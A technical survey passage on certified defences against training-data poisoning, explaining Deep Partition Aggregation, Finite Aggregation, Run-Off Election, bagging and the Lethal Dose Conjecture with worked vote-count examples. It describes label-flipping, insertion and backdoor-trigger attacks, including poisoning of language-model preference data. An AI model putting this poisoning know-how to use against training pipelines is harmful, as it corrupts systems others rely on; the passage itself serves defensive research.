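**Object detection.** A driving system has to find a sign before classifying it, and a classifier's certificate covers only the label of the image it receives. A sticker that shifts the detector's crop by a few pixels changes the classifier's whole input, and one that hides the sign leaves nothing to classify. A system that combines a detector with a certified classifier is therefore only as well protected as the detector. Xiang and Mittal built a certified defence, DetectorGuard, against attacks that hide objects from a detector. Yatsura and colleagues adapted structured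 ablation to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel.

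## Deep Partition Aggregation against poisoned training data

Data poisoning attacks happen while developers are still collecting training data, unlike stickers or altered pixels, which change the image that a finished classifier receives. The attacker inserts, removes or alters training examples so that the classifier trained on them makes the mistakes the attacker wants. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi applied the idea behind randomized ablation to this threat. Each voting model trains on a separate small part of the training set, so one bad example can influence only one vote.

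### What a poisoner can change

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues describe spam filters, recommendation engines and fake-review detectors as especially vulnerable to poisoning because these systems learn from data that users supply. A spammer can trick a filter into letting a particular message through by flagging legitimate mail as spam and marking spam as harmless.

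The spammer's method is label flipping, which changes only the labels. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds new examples with any content and any label. A clean-label attack uses slightly altered images whose labels still look right to a person. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples contain a trigger, such as a small yellow square. The trained model works normally on ordinary images but returns the attacker's chosen class for images that contain the trigger.

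Many defences try to find and remove poisoned examples before training. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that new attacks have broken most of these heuristic defences.

Levine and Feizi measure the size of an attack by counting the insertions and removals that separate the clean training set from the poisoned one. Adding or deleting an image counts as one. Altering an image or its label counts as two, because it amounts to removing the original and inserting the changed version. The same measure therefore covers the training-data changes in every attack described above.

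### A guarantee for each prediction

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) had already used the term "certified defence" for poisoning, but they meant a guarantee of a classifier's overall accuracy on test data, assuming that clean training data and test data come from similar distributions. If a model with guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% decides 10,000 loan applications, up to 500 decisions may still be wrong, and the lender cannot tell which ones. An attacker could therefore harm a chosen applicant without violating the guarantee.

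Rosenfeld and colleagues instead proposed pointwise certificates, each of which guarantees that the prediction for one input will not change unless an attacker changes the training set by more than a given amount. The certificates need no assumption about where the data came from.

In a later article, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), Rosenfeld points out that if a certified prediction is wrong, the model would have made the same mistake with clean training data. For a loan or parole decision, the certificate at least rules out tampering with the training data as the cause of the outcome.

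### One model for each part of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, works as follows for a chosen number of models k:

1. Compute a hash of every training example, which is a whole number that a fixed rule derives from the example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up all the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k. The remainder is the number of the example's partition. If the values of a CIFAR-10 photograph add up to 368,421 and k is 50, the photograph goes into partition 21.
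3. Train one base classifier on each partition, using no data from the others.
4. To classify a new image, run all k base classifiers and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower class number.

The hashes should cover a range much larger than k, so that the remainders divide the examples fairly evenly.

To prove the guarantee, suppose that ρ insertions and removals turn a clean training set T into a poisoned set U. The hash rule puts each example into exactly one partition, so at most ρ partitions differ between T and U. Every other partition produces the same base classifier, which casts the same vote.

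Write n_c for the number of votes that the winning class c receives from the models trained on T, and n_c′ for the votes of a rival c′. After the attack, c still has at least n_c − ρ votes and the rival has at most n_c′ + ρ. The prediction stays the same if, for every rival,

n_c − ρ ≥ n_c′ + ρ + t(c′),

where t(c′) is 1 if the rival has the lower class number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. Solving for ρ gives the certified attack size:

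⌊(n_c − max over c′ of (n_c′ + t(c′))) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. As in the patch certificate, each captured vote can cut the margin by two.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 35 voting for "ship", 10 for "airplane" and five for other classes. "Airplane" would win a tie because it has the lower class number, so the certified size is ⌊(35 − 10 − 1)/2⌋ = 12. After twelve well-placed insertions, "ship" still leads by 23 votes to 22, and a thirteenth could reverse the result. Altering an image may affect two partitions, the one it leaves and the one it enters, so the same certificate covers six altered images. The tie rule makes no difference here because the margin is odd, but if "ship" had 34 votes, it would lower the certified size from 12 to 11.

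The proof allows the attacker to know the hash rule, the training procedure and the test image, and assumes that one poisoned example can control the vote of the model trained on it. With a pixel-sum hash, an attacker can send an inserted image to any partition by adjusting a few pixels, so twelve insertions can reach twelve different models.

A defender usually has only the training set U, which may already contain poison. DPA can still issue a useful certificate from U, unlike PatchCleanser on an attacked image, because the number of changes between U and the clean set T is the same in both directions. If the models trained on U vote 35 to 10, every training set within twelve changes of U gives the same answer, including T if it is that close. However, poison can reduce the margin, and five insertions can lower a certified size from 12 to 7.

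### Conditions on the hash and the training

The partition an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself. Suppose a defender instead gives the first 1,000 images in a file to the first model, the next 1,000 to the second, and so on for 50 models. An attacker who inserts one image at the start of the file pushes one image across every boundary. This changes all 50 training sets, so the proof no longer provides any guarantee.

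*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the same condition to networks of connected items, where the examples are not independent. Its hash assigns each connection to a partition based on the features of the two items it joins, so each connection belongs to exactly one partition, whatever the attacker does to the others.

Statistics computed over the whole training set can also break the guarantee. For their supervised models, Levine and Feizi started from code that scaled pixel values with constants computed from all training images, even when a model trained on only a few of them. One inserted image would change those constants and could affect every model, so they computed the constants separately for each partition.

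Training must be deterministic as well. Neural networks normally start from random weights and process randomly cropped images in random order, so two training runs on the same data can produce models that classify a test image differently. A model's vote could then change even if its partition contains no poison. Levine and Feizi sort the images in each partition by their pixel values and labels before training, and fix the random seed, the number that determines all later random choices. Chen and colleagues list this need for reproducible training among the drawbacks of such defences.

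The seed also affects accuracy. In a version of the method that learns features from unlabelled images, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 models on MNIST and got 91.6% clean accuracy when every model used the same seed and 93.9% when each used its own. With separate seeds, the individual models were slightly less accurate, but their mistakes overlapped less, so the vote corrected more of them.

Applying randomized ablation directly would mean drawing each model's training set at random, so the sets could overlap. Levine and Feizi compared this with their fixed, disjoint partitions. With 60,000 training labels, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, random sets expose 15.4% of the models to a flipped label, while disjoint sets expose at most 16.7%. But disjoint sets give an exact guarantee with a limited number of models. At about the same time, Jia and colleagues certified random training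 sets, an approach known as bagging, but their guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Choosing the number of models

A unanimous vote among k models certifies an attack size of k/2 at most, so large certificates require many models. But each example trains only one model, so more models means less training data for each. Levine and Feizi tested this trade-off on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes:

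| Dataset | Models k | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
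| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, a model trained on 20 images is wrong half the time, but the vote of 3,000 such models is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread over nine other classes. Increasing the number of models, k, from 1,200 to 3,000 raised the median certificate by only 14%, from 448 to 509. The maximum certificate rose from 600 to 1,500, so the median fell from three quarters of the maximum to about a third.

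On CIFAR-10, adding models lowered the median, because photographs are much harder to learn from a few examples. With 50 images per model, the vote was right on fewer than half of the test images even without an attack, so there is no median.

On CIFAR-10, the best median guarantee covers nine inserted or removed images, which is 0.018% of the 50,000 training images, or four altered ones. Adding ten images therefore exceeds the guarantee for more than half of the test images. Clean accuracy also falls to 70.2%, from 93.0% for an ordinary network. The guarantee on MNIST is much stronger, covering 509 insertions, or 0.85% of its 60,000 images.

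The traffic-sign result is better than the CIFAR-10 one relative to class size. Twenty insertions are roughly 2% of the 900 or so training images GTSRB has per class, compared with about 0.2% for nine insertions into a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Levine and Feizi improved the traffic-sign result further by evening out the brightness and contrast of the images, which raised clean accuracy with 50 models from 89.2% to 91.8% and the median from 20 to 23. They suggest this helps because a small partition may contain no pictures of some signs in some kinds of light.

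Total training time grows with the number of models, although each model trains faster. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics card, and the 3,000 MNIST models took 13.5 hours. Several cards can share the work, since the models do not depend on one another.

### When only the labels are suspect

If an attacker can change labels but not images, a defender can certify robustness to much larger attacks. This threat model fits a company that takes its own photographs and hires outside workers to label them. It doesn't fit images collected from the web, since the attacker may have supplied the images too.

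Rosenfeld and colleagues built the first pointwise certificate for label flipping by smoothing over the labels. Their classifier's prediction is equivalent to flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a model on the result, repeating this for every possible pattern of flips, and taking the most common answer. With two classes, if the winning class has a share p of the votes, the prediction withstands r adversarial flips as long as

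r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))).

Training that many models was infeasible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used only linear models, fitted by least squares on fixed image features. Such a model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the images. A standard inequality for sums of independent random numbers then bounds p without training more models.

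The method has to calculate vote shares exactly, because with q = 0.1, certifying 100 flips by this formula requires the losing class to have less than about 10⁻¹⁵³ of the votes, which no realistic sample could establish. A tighter version of the bound certifies about twice as many flips for the same share, but it still needs extremely lopsided votes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked an undefended classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. For more than 99% of the test images, they could change the prediction by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels (1.3%), choosing the labels separately for each image. Their own classifier provably labelled 81.3% of the images correctly under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, their method correctly classified half of the test images and certified them against 175 flips.

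Levine and Feizi's version for this threat model, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), trains every model on all the training images but gives each model the labels from only one partition. It sorts the images by pixel value and assigns image i to partition i mod k. Label flips cannot change the sorted order, so each flip affects one partition and counts as one change. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the same formula gives the certified number of flips. The theorem assumes that no image appears twice in the training set.

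Assigning the sorted images to partitions in turn also makes the partitions equal in size, whereas a hash makes them only approximately equal. Equal sizes help because a model usually loses more accuracy from having ten images too few than it gains from having ten extra. On MNIST with 3,000 models, sorting raised the median certificate from 606 label flips with the pixel-sum hash to 645.

To avoid training every model on all the images, Levine and Feizi first train one shared network on the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 they use SimCLR, which teaches a network to produce similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured copies of the same picture. Each base classifier is then a small linear model that learns from its own few labels. The images must be clean because one poisoned image could influence every base classifier through the shared network.

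| Dataset | Models k | Clean accuracy | Median certified robustness (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, the median certified number of label flips rose from 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues to 392, or 0.78% of the training labels. Both methods used SimCLR features. On MNIST, Rosenfeld and colleagues could not certify most images against even 200 flips, and their clean accuracy was below 60%. Part of the gap on MNIST probably comes from their features, which were 30 components extracted with a simple statistical method.

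Training twenty times as many models lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only two points for SS-DPA, compared with 26 for ordinary DPA. Learning useful features from photographs takes many images, but a network that has learned them needs only a few labels to tell which class is which. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi split the 13,007 training images of the MNIST digits 1 and 7 into two clusters without using labels, then counted each label as one vote on which cluster contained which digit. The classifier got 95.5% of the test images right, and each of those predictions was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

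Like DPA, SS-DPA assumes that one flipped label is enough to control a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues instead compute how many flips an attacker needs to push each base classifier to each other class, then find the fewest total flips that reverse the vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties. The attacker has to change four models' votes, so SS-DPA certifies three flips. If changing each model's vote takes at least 40 flips, the new method certifies at least 159.

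Mohgaonkar and colleagues questioned whether large numbers of models are necessary. On CIFAR-10, using strongly regularised base classifiers that react little to any single label, they obtained a median certificate of 219 label flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000. A single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 models can never certify more than 500.

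The newer medians do not exceed Levine and Feizi's 392, but they aren't directly comparable to it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use different base classifiers and take the median over only the correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi take it over all test images. The tight calculation is for infinitely wide networks and holds only approximately for real ones.

### Test images that carry a trigger

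DPA's certificate covers changes to the training set while the test image stays the same. A backdoor attacker changes the training set and also adds a trigger to the test image. DPA can guarantee that poisoning within the certified size does not change the prediction for the image with the trigger, but not that this prediction matches the one for the image without it.

Suppose 50 models trained on clean data vote 35 to 10 for "stop" on a photograph of a stop sign, so the certified size is 12. When someone sticks a yellow square on the sign, the vote shifts to 26 for "stop" and 21 for "speed limit", which would win a tie. The certified size falls to 2. An attacker who inserts five pictures of yellow squares labeled "speed limit" may be able to reverse the second prediction. The certificate for the sign without the sticker remains valid, but it doesn't protect a car approaching the sign with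 the sticker. If the square alone fools models trained on clean data, as an adversarial patch would, DPA may certify the wrong label.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, state that these defences stop backdoors provided that the trigger would not succeed without poisoned training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd, in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), list DPA as a defence against poisoning but not against backdoors, and say that their own method, a vote over groups of pixels, protects against both. The two descriptions are compatible, since DPA protects against the poisoned training data in a backdoor attack but not against the trigger. The medians in the tables come from test images without triggers, so they do not show how large the certificates would be for images with them.

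### A separate budget for each test image

DPA's certified accuracy assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. At an attack size of nine on CIFAR-10, half of the images are correct and certified, and each of the others might be misclassified after nine training-set changes chosen for that image. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for the whole test set. Certified accuracy is the right measure against an attacker targeting one particular image, but it overstates the damage from one who wants to lower accuracy in general.

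Three models might vote on three test images, with two possible classes, so that models 1 and 2 classify the first image correctly, models 1 and 3 the second, and models 2 and 3 the third. One poisoned example can reverse any of these 2–1 votes, so DPA certifies none of them against a single insertion. But whichever model the attacker changes, one of the three images keeps its correct label. Chen and colleagues compute this collective guarantee by solving an optimisation problem for the largest number of predictions that one poisoning budget can change at once. The exact problem becomes too hard for large test sets, so they solve it for small groups of images and add up the results, which still gives a valid lower bound on the number of predictions that stay unchanged.

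Practical attacks may also be weaker than the proof allows, because one poisoned example seldom controls a whole model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests a vote among 20 language models against a 2024 attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data, the examples used to teach a model which answers people prefer. For one target topic, the attack succeeded in 35.7% of cases against a single model and in 1.5% against the vote. By Levine and Feizi's formula, a vote among 20 models can be certified against at most ten insertions, so no certificate covers an attack this large. The test used only one attack, and an attacker who designs the poison to sway many models in the same direction might do better.

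## Sharper poisoning certificates from Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

Adding models to Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) lets it certify predictions against larger attacks, but leaves less training data for each model. Two later defences from Feizi's group certify more images without reducing the data each model trains on. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reuses each training example in several models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the models vote.

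### Reusing each example in several models

Finite Aggregation has two settings. Each model trains on a share 1/k of the data, and each example reaches d models.

1. A hash splits the training set into kd parts.
2. A fixed rule copies each part into d of the kd training subsets, so that every subset receives exactly d parts.
3. One model trains on each subset, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the lower class number.

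Each part holds 1/(kd) of the data and each subset holds d parts, so each model trains on 1/k of the data, as in DPA. With d = 1, the method is DPA.

With k = 3 and d = 3, there are nine parts and nine models. Suppose part 1 goes to models 1, 2 and 3, part 2 to models 2, 3 and 4, and so on, until part 9 goes to models 9, 1 and 2. (Wang and colleagues space the copies by fixed pseudo-random steps instead.) On one photograph, models 1, 4 and 7 vote for "deer", "dog" and "frog" respectively, and the other six vote for "cat". "Cat" leads each rival by five votes and has the lowest class number.

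An attacker who wants the answer "dog" inserts one poisoned example, which reaches three consecutive models, two that vote for "cat" and one that does not. Changing a "cat" vote to "dog" cuts the lead of "cat" over "dog" by two, changing a "deer" or "frog" vote cuts it by one, and an existing "dog" vote can't reduce it. The lead therefore shrinks by at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. At worst, the vote ends in a 4–4 tie, which "cat" wins, so the prediction is certified against one insertion.

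A defender who ignored how the three models had voted would have to assume that "cat" lost all three votes, which would shrink the lead by six and leave no certificate. DPA with three models can certify one insertion only if all three agree, because changing one vote can reverse a 2–1 result.

The general rule needs one number for each part and each rival class c′. This number, the part's power, adds up over the d models that train on the part: 2 for each model that votes for the winner c, 0 for each that already votes for c′, and 1 for each that votes for anything else. The prediction withstands ρ insertions and removals if, for every rival,

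(sum of the ρ largest powers) ≤ n_c − n_c′ − t(c′),

where n_c and n_c′ are the vote counts and t(c′) is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise.

This holds because ρ changes alter at most ρ parts, and a model trained on none of those parts votes as before. At worst, every other model ends up voting for c′, which reduces the winner's lead over c′ by exactly the amounts in the powers. If two altered parts reach the same model, the sum counts that model twice, so the bound is still valid but more conservative.

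A part's power is at most 2d. If every part had power 2d, the condition would be DPA's, scaled to kd votes. For the same votes, the new certificate is therefore never smaller than DPA's, and it is larger when models that share a part disagree with one another.

### What the extra models gain

With d = 32, Wang and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies:

| Dataset | k | Attack size | DPA | Finite Aggregation |
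|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 15 | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% |

The largest gains were 3.05 points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The GTSRB gain comes from the 100-way split, which a defender would not choose at that attack size because the 50-way split certifies nearly twice as many images. With the 50-way split, the gain at the same attack size was 2.18 points.

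Clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, it was 70.2% for DPA and 70.4% for Finite Aggregation, and the average single model classified about 56% of test images correctly in both cases. The improvement comes from the certificate, not from better models. With the same 1,600 votes, the new formula certified robustness to a larger attack than DPA's formula for 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images, usually by one insertion.

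The gains fade at large attack sizes. To be certified at size 20 with k = 50, a class must lead by about 80% of the votes. Nearly every part then affects mostly models that vote for the winner, so its power is close to 2d. On MNIST at size 500, Rezaei and colleagues report 31.1% for Finite Aggregation with d = 32 and 32.4% for DPA.

Finite Aggregation needs d times as many models, and each takes as long to train as before. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, Rezaei and colleagues measured training time on one graphics card at about 3 hours for the ordinary partitions and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

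### Random subsets and their error rate

Bagging also lets the training subsets overlap, but draws them at random. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train each model on m examples drawn from the n available, with repeats allowed. If an attacker alters r of the examples, a random subset misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^m. At most a share

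Δ = 1 − (1 − r/n)^m

of all possible subsets contain an altered example. The prediction holds if the winner's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. This is the argument behind randomized ablation, with training examples in place of pixels. For CIFAR-10 with m = 500 and ten altered images, Δ is 9.5%, so the winner needs a lead of about 19 percentage points. Ten inserted images require only about half that lead.

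Bagging has practical advantages over partitioning. It allows random training, whereas DPA requires deterministic training, and the number of models does not depend on the subset size. With 1,000 models trained on 100 examples each, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST images against 100 poisoned examples. On the easier task of distinguishing 1s from 7s, they certified 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples, while earlier certificates covering changes to both images and labels certified no images.

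But nobody can train a model on every possible subset, so Jia and colleagues estimate the vote shares from their 1,000 models. They allow a 0.1% chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong and divide this allowance equally among the 10,000 test images, so each estimate must be very cautious. If the winner gets 500 of the 1,000 votes and the runner-up gets 200, the lower bound on the winner's share is only about 41% and the upper bound on the runner-up's share is about 28%. The lead shrinks from 30 points to less than 15.

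The 0.1% guarantee also covers only a fixed number of predictions. If a company deployed the classifier with the same error allowance of one in ten million per image, the bound on the chance of at least one false certificate would rise to 10% after a million images and 100% after ten million. The company could give later images ever smaller allowances, but their certificates would shrink. Certificates based on an exact vote count avoid this problem because they have no chance of error to add up across images.

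Wang and colleagues compared published results on CIFAR-10. Exact partitioning certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. The random-subset methods of Jia and colleagues and of a 2020 paper led by Ruoxin Chen certified less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20, with a 0.1% error rate.

However, Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change, while it counts as two under partitioning. The comparison is therefore fair for insertions, which Wang and colleagues consider the most practical attack, but it does not show that partitioning is better against alterations. On MNIST, 100 alterations are an attack of size 200 for DPA. At that size, DPA with 1,200 models certified 86.5% of images, compared with 91.1% for random subsets. Differences in the networks and subset sizes may account for some of the gap.

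A defender could also draw a fixed collection of random subsets once and count the votes exactly. Chen and colleagues found that some examples then land in many subsets by chance, and an attacker can choose to poison those. The certified number of poisoned examples must be smaller than any number of examples that can together influence more than half of the models. They proposed hash bagging, which uses several hash functions that each divide the data into separate partitions, so every example lands in at most one subset per hash function. With d hash functions and k partitions each, this produces kd models that each see 1/k of the data, as Finite Aggregation does, but with a different pattern of overlap.

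As d grows without limit, Finite Aggregation approaches one of the random selection schemes in the 2020 paper, in which each subset includes each example independently with probability 1/k. Wang and colleagues also derived a certificate for this limit, but computing it exactly would take a number of models that grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

### A run-off between two classes

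In all the methods so far, a model that votes for neither the winner nor the runner-up adds nothing to the winner's lead. Run-Off Election uses these models in a second round:

1. Each model votes for its favourite class, and the two classes with the most votes become finalists.
2. Every model votes for whichever finalist it scores higher, and the majority wins.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph. In the first round, "ship" gets 20 votes, "airplane" 14 and "truck" 10, and the other six are spread across other classes. DPA's formula gives a certified size of ⌊(20 − 14 − 1)/2⌋ = 2, since "airplane" wins ties. In the second round, 12 of the 16 models that voted for neither finalist prefer "ship", which wins by 32 votes to 18.

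The larger lead does not directly give a certificate, because the attacker can also manipulate the first round. Rezaei and colleagues compute the fewest training-set changes that an attack on each round would need and take the smaller number. To do this, they count how many changes let one class overtake another. With ordinary partitions, as in DPA, this is half the lead, or half of one more than the lead if the leading class wins ties, rounded up.

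For "ship" to lose the final to "airplane", which is already a finalist, "airplane" must make up 14 votes, which takes seven changes. Any other class must first overtake "airplane" to reach the final and then beat "ship" there. "Truck" needs three changes to overtake "airplane" in the first round. If "ship" would beat "truck" by 31 to 19 in a final, "truck" needs seven changes to win it. The same poisoned models may count toward both requirements, so Rezaei and colleagues take the larger number, again seven, instead of adding the two.

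**Missing the final.** The attacker can also keep "ship" out of the final by getting two classes past it in the first round. Each captured "ship" vote goes to only one of them, cutting that class's deficit by two and the other's by one. If i and j are the two deficits, the smallest number of changes F(i, j) follows from the recursion

F(i, j) = 1 + min{F(i − 1, j − 2), F(i − 2, j − 1)},

which stops when either deficit is at most 1. The answer at that point is half the larger deficit, rounded up. "Airplane" is 6 votes behind "ship", and "truck" is 10 behind and loses ties, so the deficits are 6 and 11 and the recursion gives six changes. Moving five "ship" votes to "truck" and one to "airplane" leaves 14 for "ship" and 15 for each of the others. Five changes are not enough.

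The smallest attack on this photograph therefore takes six changes, so the certified size rises from 2 to 5. With two rounds of voting, the prediction is now easiest to change by attacking the first round rather than the contest with the runner-up.

The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation's overlapping subsets, but there the attacker can't choose the affected models one by one, so the recursion no longer works. Rezaei and colleagues add the two deficits together and bound how much poisoning each part of the data can reduce the sum. A model the attacker controls reduces the sum by three if it had voted for the winner and by one if it had voted for an unrelated class.

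### Gains from the run-off and from repeated training

Run-Off Election needs no extra training because it uses scores that the models already compute. Rezaei and colleagues report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. Boosted DPA, which an anonymous reviewer suggested, trains 32 networks on each partition with different random seeds and averages their scores before the vote.

| Method | Networks trained | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 15 | Size 20 |
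|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted DPA | 1,600 | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

The run-off added about two to three points to DPA, well above the 0.2-point spread between repeated training runs. At size 15 and above, it matched or beat Finite Aggregation while using 1/32 as many networks. The gains were larger with more, weaker models, reaching 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 with k = 250 and 4.7 on MNIST.

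The run-off can also lower accuracy slightly, because models that classify an image poorly now vote in the final round. On GTSRB with k = 100, certified accuracy at size 5 fell from 46.2% to 46.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues report that boosted DPA with the run-off improves on Finite Aggregation by 12 to 27 points. The 27-point gain is the CIFAR-10 result at size 20, and the run-off accounts for less than one of those points. Boosted DPA with 16 networks per partition certified only 26.0% there, and doubling the number of networks added 21 points. In their GTSRB results and in the CIFAR-10 results for k = 250, doubling it added less than one point. Because the 27-point gain comes from one unusual configuration, the gains of up to 13 points on MNIST and 14 on GTSRB are a better guide to what the combination can do.

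### Work in 2026

In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition voting, citing DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election, as the state of the art against general poisoning. Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election keep DPA's assumption that one poisoned example controls every model trained on it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact calculation for label flips drops this assumption, so finding the fewest flips that reverse the vote becomes a knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

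Splitting the data further can lower the certificates on MNIST, as it did on CIFAR-10. With strongly regularised models, the median certificate was 356 label flips with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, more models gave larger certificates. On the digits 1 and 7, one model trained on all the data kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best voting ensemble's had fallen to zero. Their work has no comparable calculation for inserted images, so a defender who collects images from strangers still has to rely on voting.

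Other work in 2026 changes what counts as one poisoned item. In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data, and a malicious client can send arbitrary updates. Many defences look for updates that stand out statistically, so an attacker can evade them by making malicious updates look ordinary. *CARVY-FL* instead divides the clients into separate groups and has the groups' models vote, with a guarantee on accuracy for a given number of malicious clients. For graphs, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* includes in its certificate the largest number of partitions that one poisoned item can affect, a number that depends on the hash.

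## The Lethal Dose Conjecture on how much poison a defence can tolerate

Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election usually certify only a few percentage points more images than Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient training method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence that trains on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

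CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If classifying a test image correctly takes 1,000 clean training images, N/n is 50,000/1,000, or 50. If 50 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 contains one poisoned image on average, so a method that needs 1,000 images can hardly avoid the poison. The conjecture gives only the order of magnitude, so the true limit could be 20 or 200.

### The exact statement

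A learner is a procedure, possibly a random one, that turns a training set into a classifier. Take an input x₀, its most probable label y₀, and a success rate τ, such as 90%. The conjecture has two parts:

- n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts y₀ with probability at least τ.
- For every N and every plausible learner, an attacker can alter a clean training set of N examples so that the learner predicts y₀ no more often than by chance. The average attack size is at most a constant times N/n.

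The size of an attack is the number of samples inserted plus the number removed, as for DPA, and the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody had already shown that learning remains possible if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The conjecture puts the largest tolerable share at about 1/n.

The word "plausible" excludes programs that ignore their training data. A program that always answers "cat" needs no examples, classifies every cat correctly, and cannot be poisoned. Wang and colleagues define plausible learners separately for each task, usually by requiring that the predictions follow the labels in the training set.

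The conjecture applies to each input separately because some inputs are harder than others. On MNIST, a 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8 or a 9, so it should tolerate more poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) proposes the same relationship, measuring how easy an input is by how often it is classified correctly during training. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture, like DPA's certified accuracy, overestimates an attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere.

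### Matching clusters to labels

In their simplest case, Wang and colleagues assume that a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the images into k clusters, one for each class, so the learner only has to match labels to clusters. Levine and Feizi's experiment with two unlabelled clusters of 1s and 7s came close to this case. A learner counts as plausible if swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training set also swaps its probabilities of answering "cat" and "dog".

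Suppose x₀ is a cat. The probability that a clean training set of n examples contains neither cats nor dogs is (1 − 2/k)ⁿ. Swapping the two labels then changes nothing, so a plausible learner must give both answers the same probability, at most one half each. Therefore

P(correct) ≤ 1 − ½ · (1 − 2/k)ⁿ.

With 100 classes, a 90% success rate takes at least 80 examples. A learner that memorizes the label of every cluster it has seen reaches 90% with about 230, so n lies between 80 and about 230.

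Suppose the learner now has 50,000 examples, 500 per class. The attacker picks a label that the learner gives to x₀ with a probability of at most 1%, say "dog", and swaps the labels of all cats and dogs. This also swaps the learner's probabilities for the two labels, so it now answers "cat" at most 1% of the time. The attacker has relabelled 1,000 images, which is an attack size of 2,000. Since N/n lies between 217 and 625, the attack size is three to nine times N/n, whatever the defence. The number of classes hardly affects this ratio.

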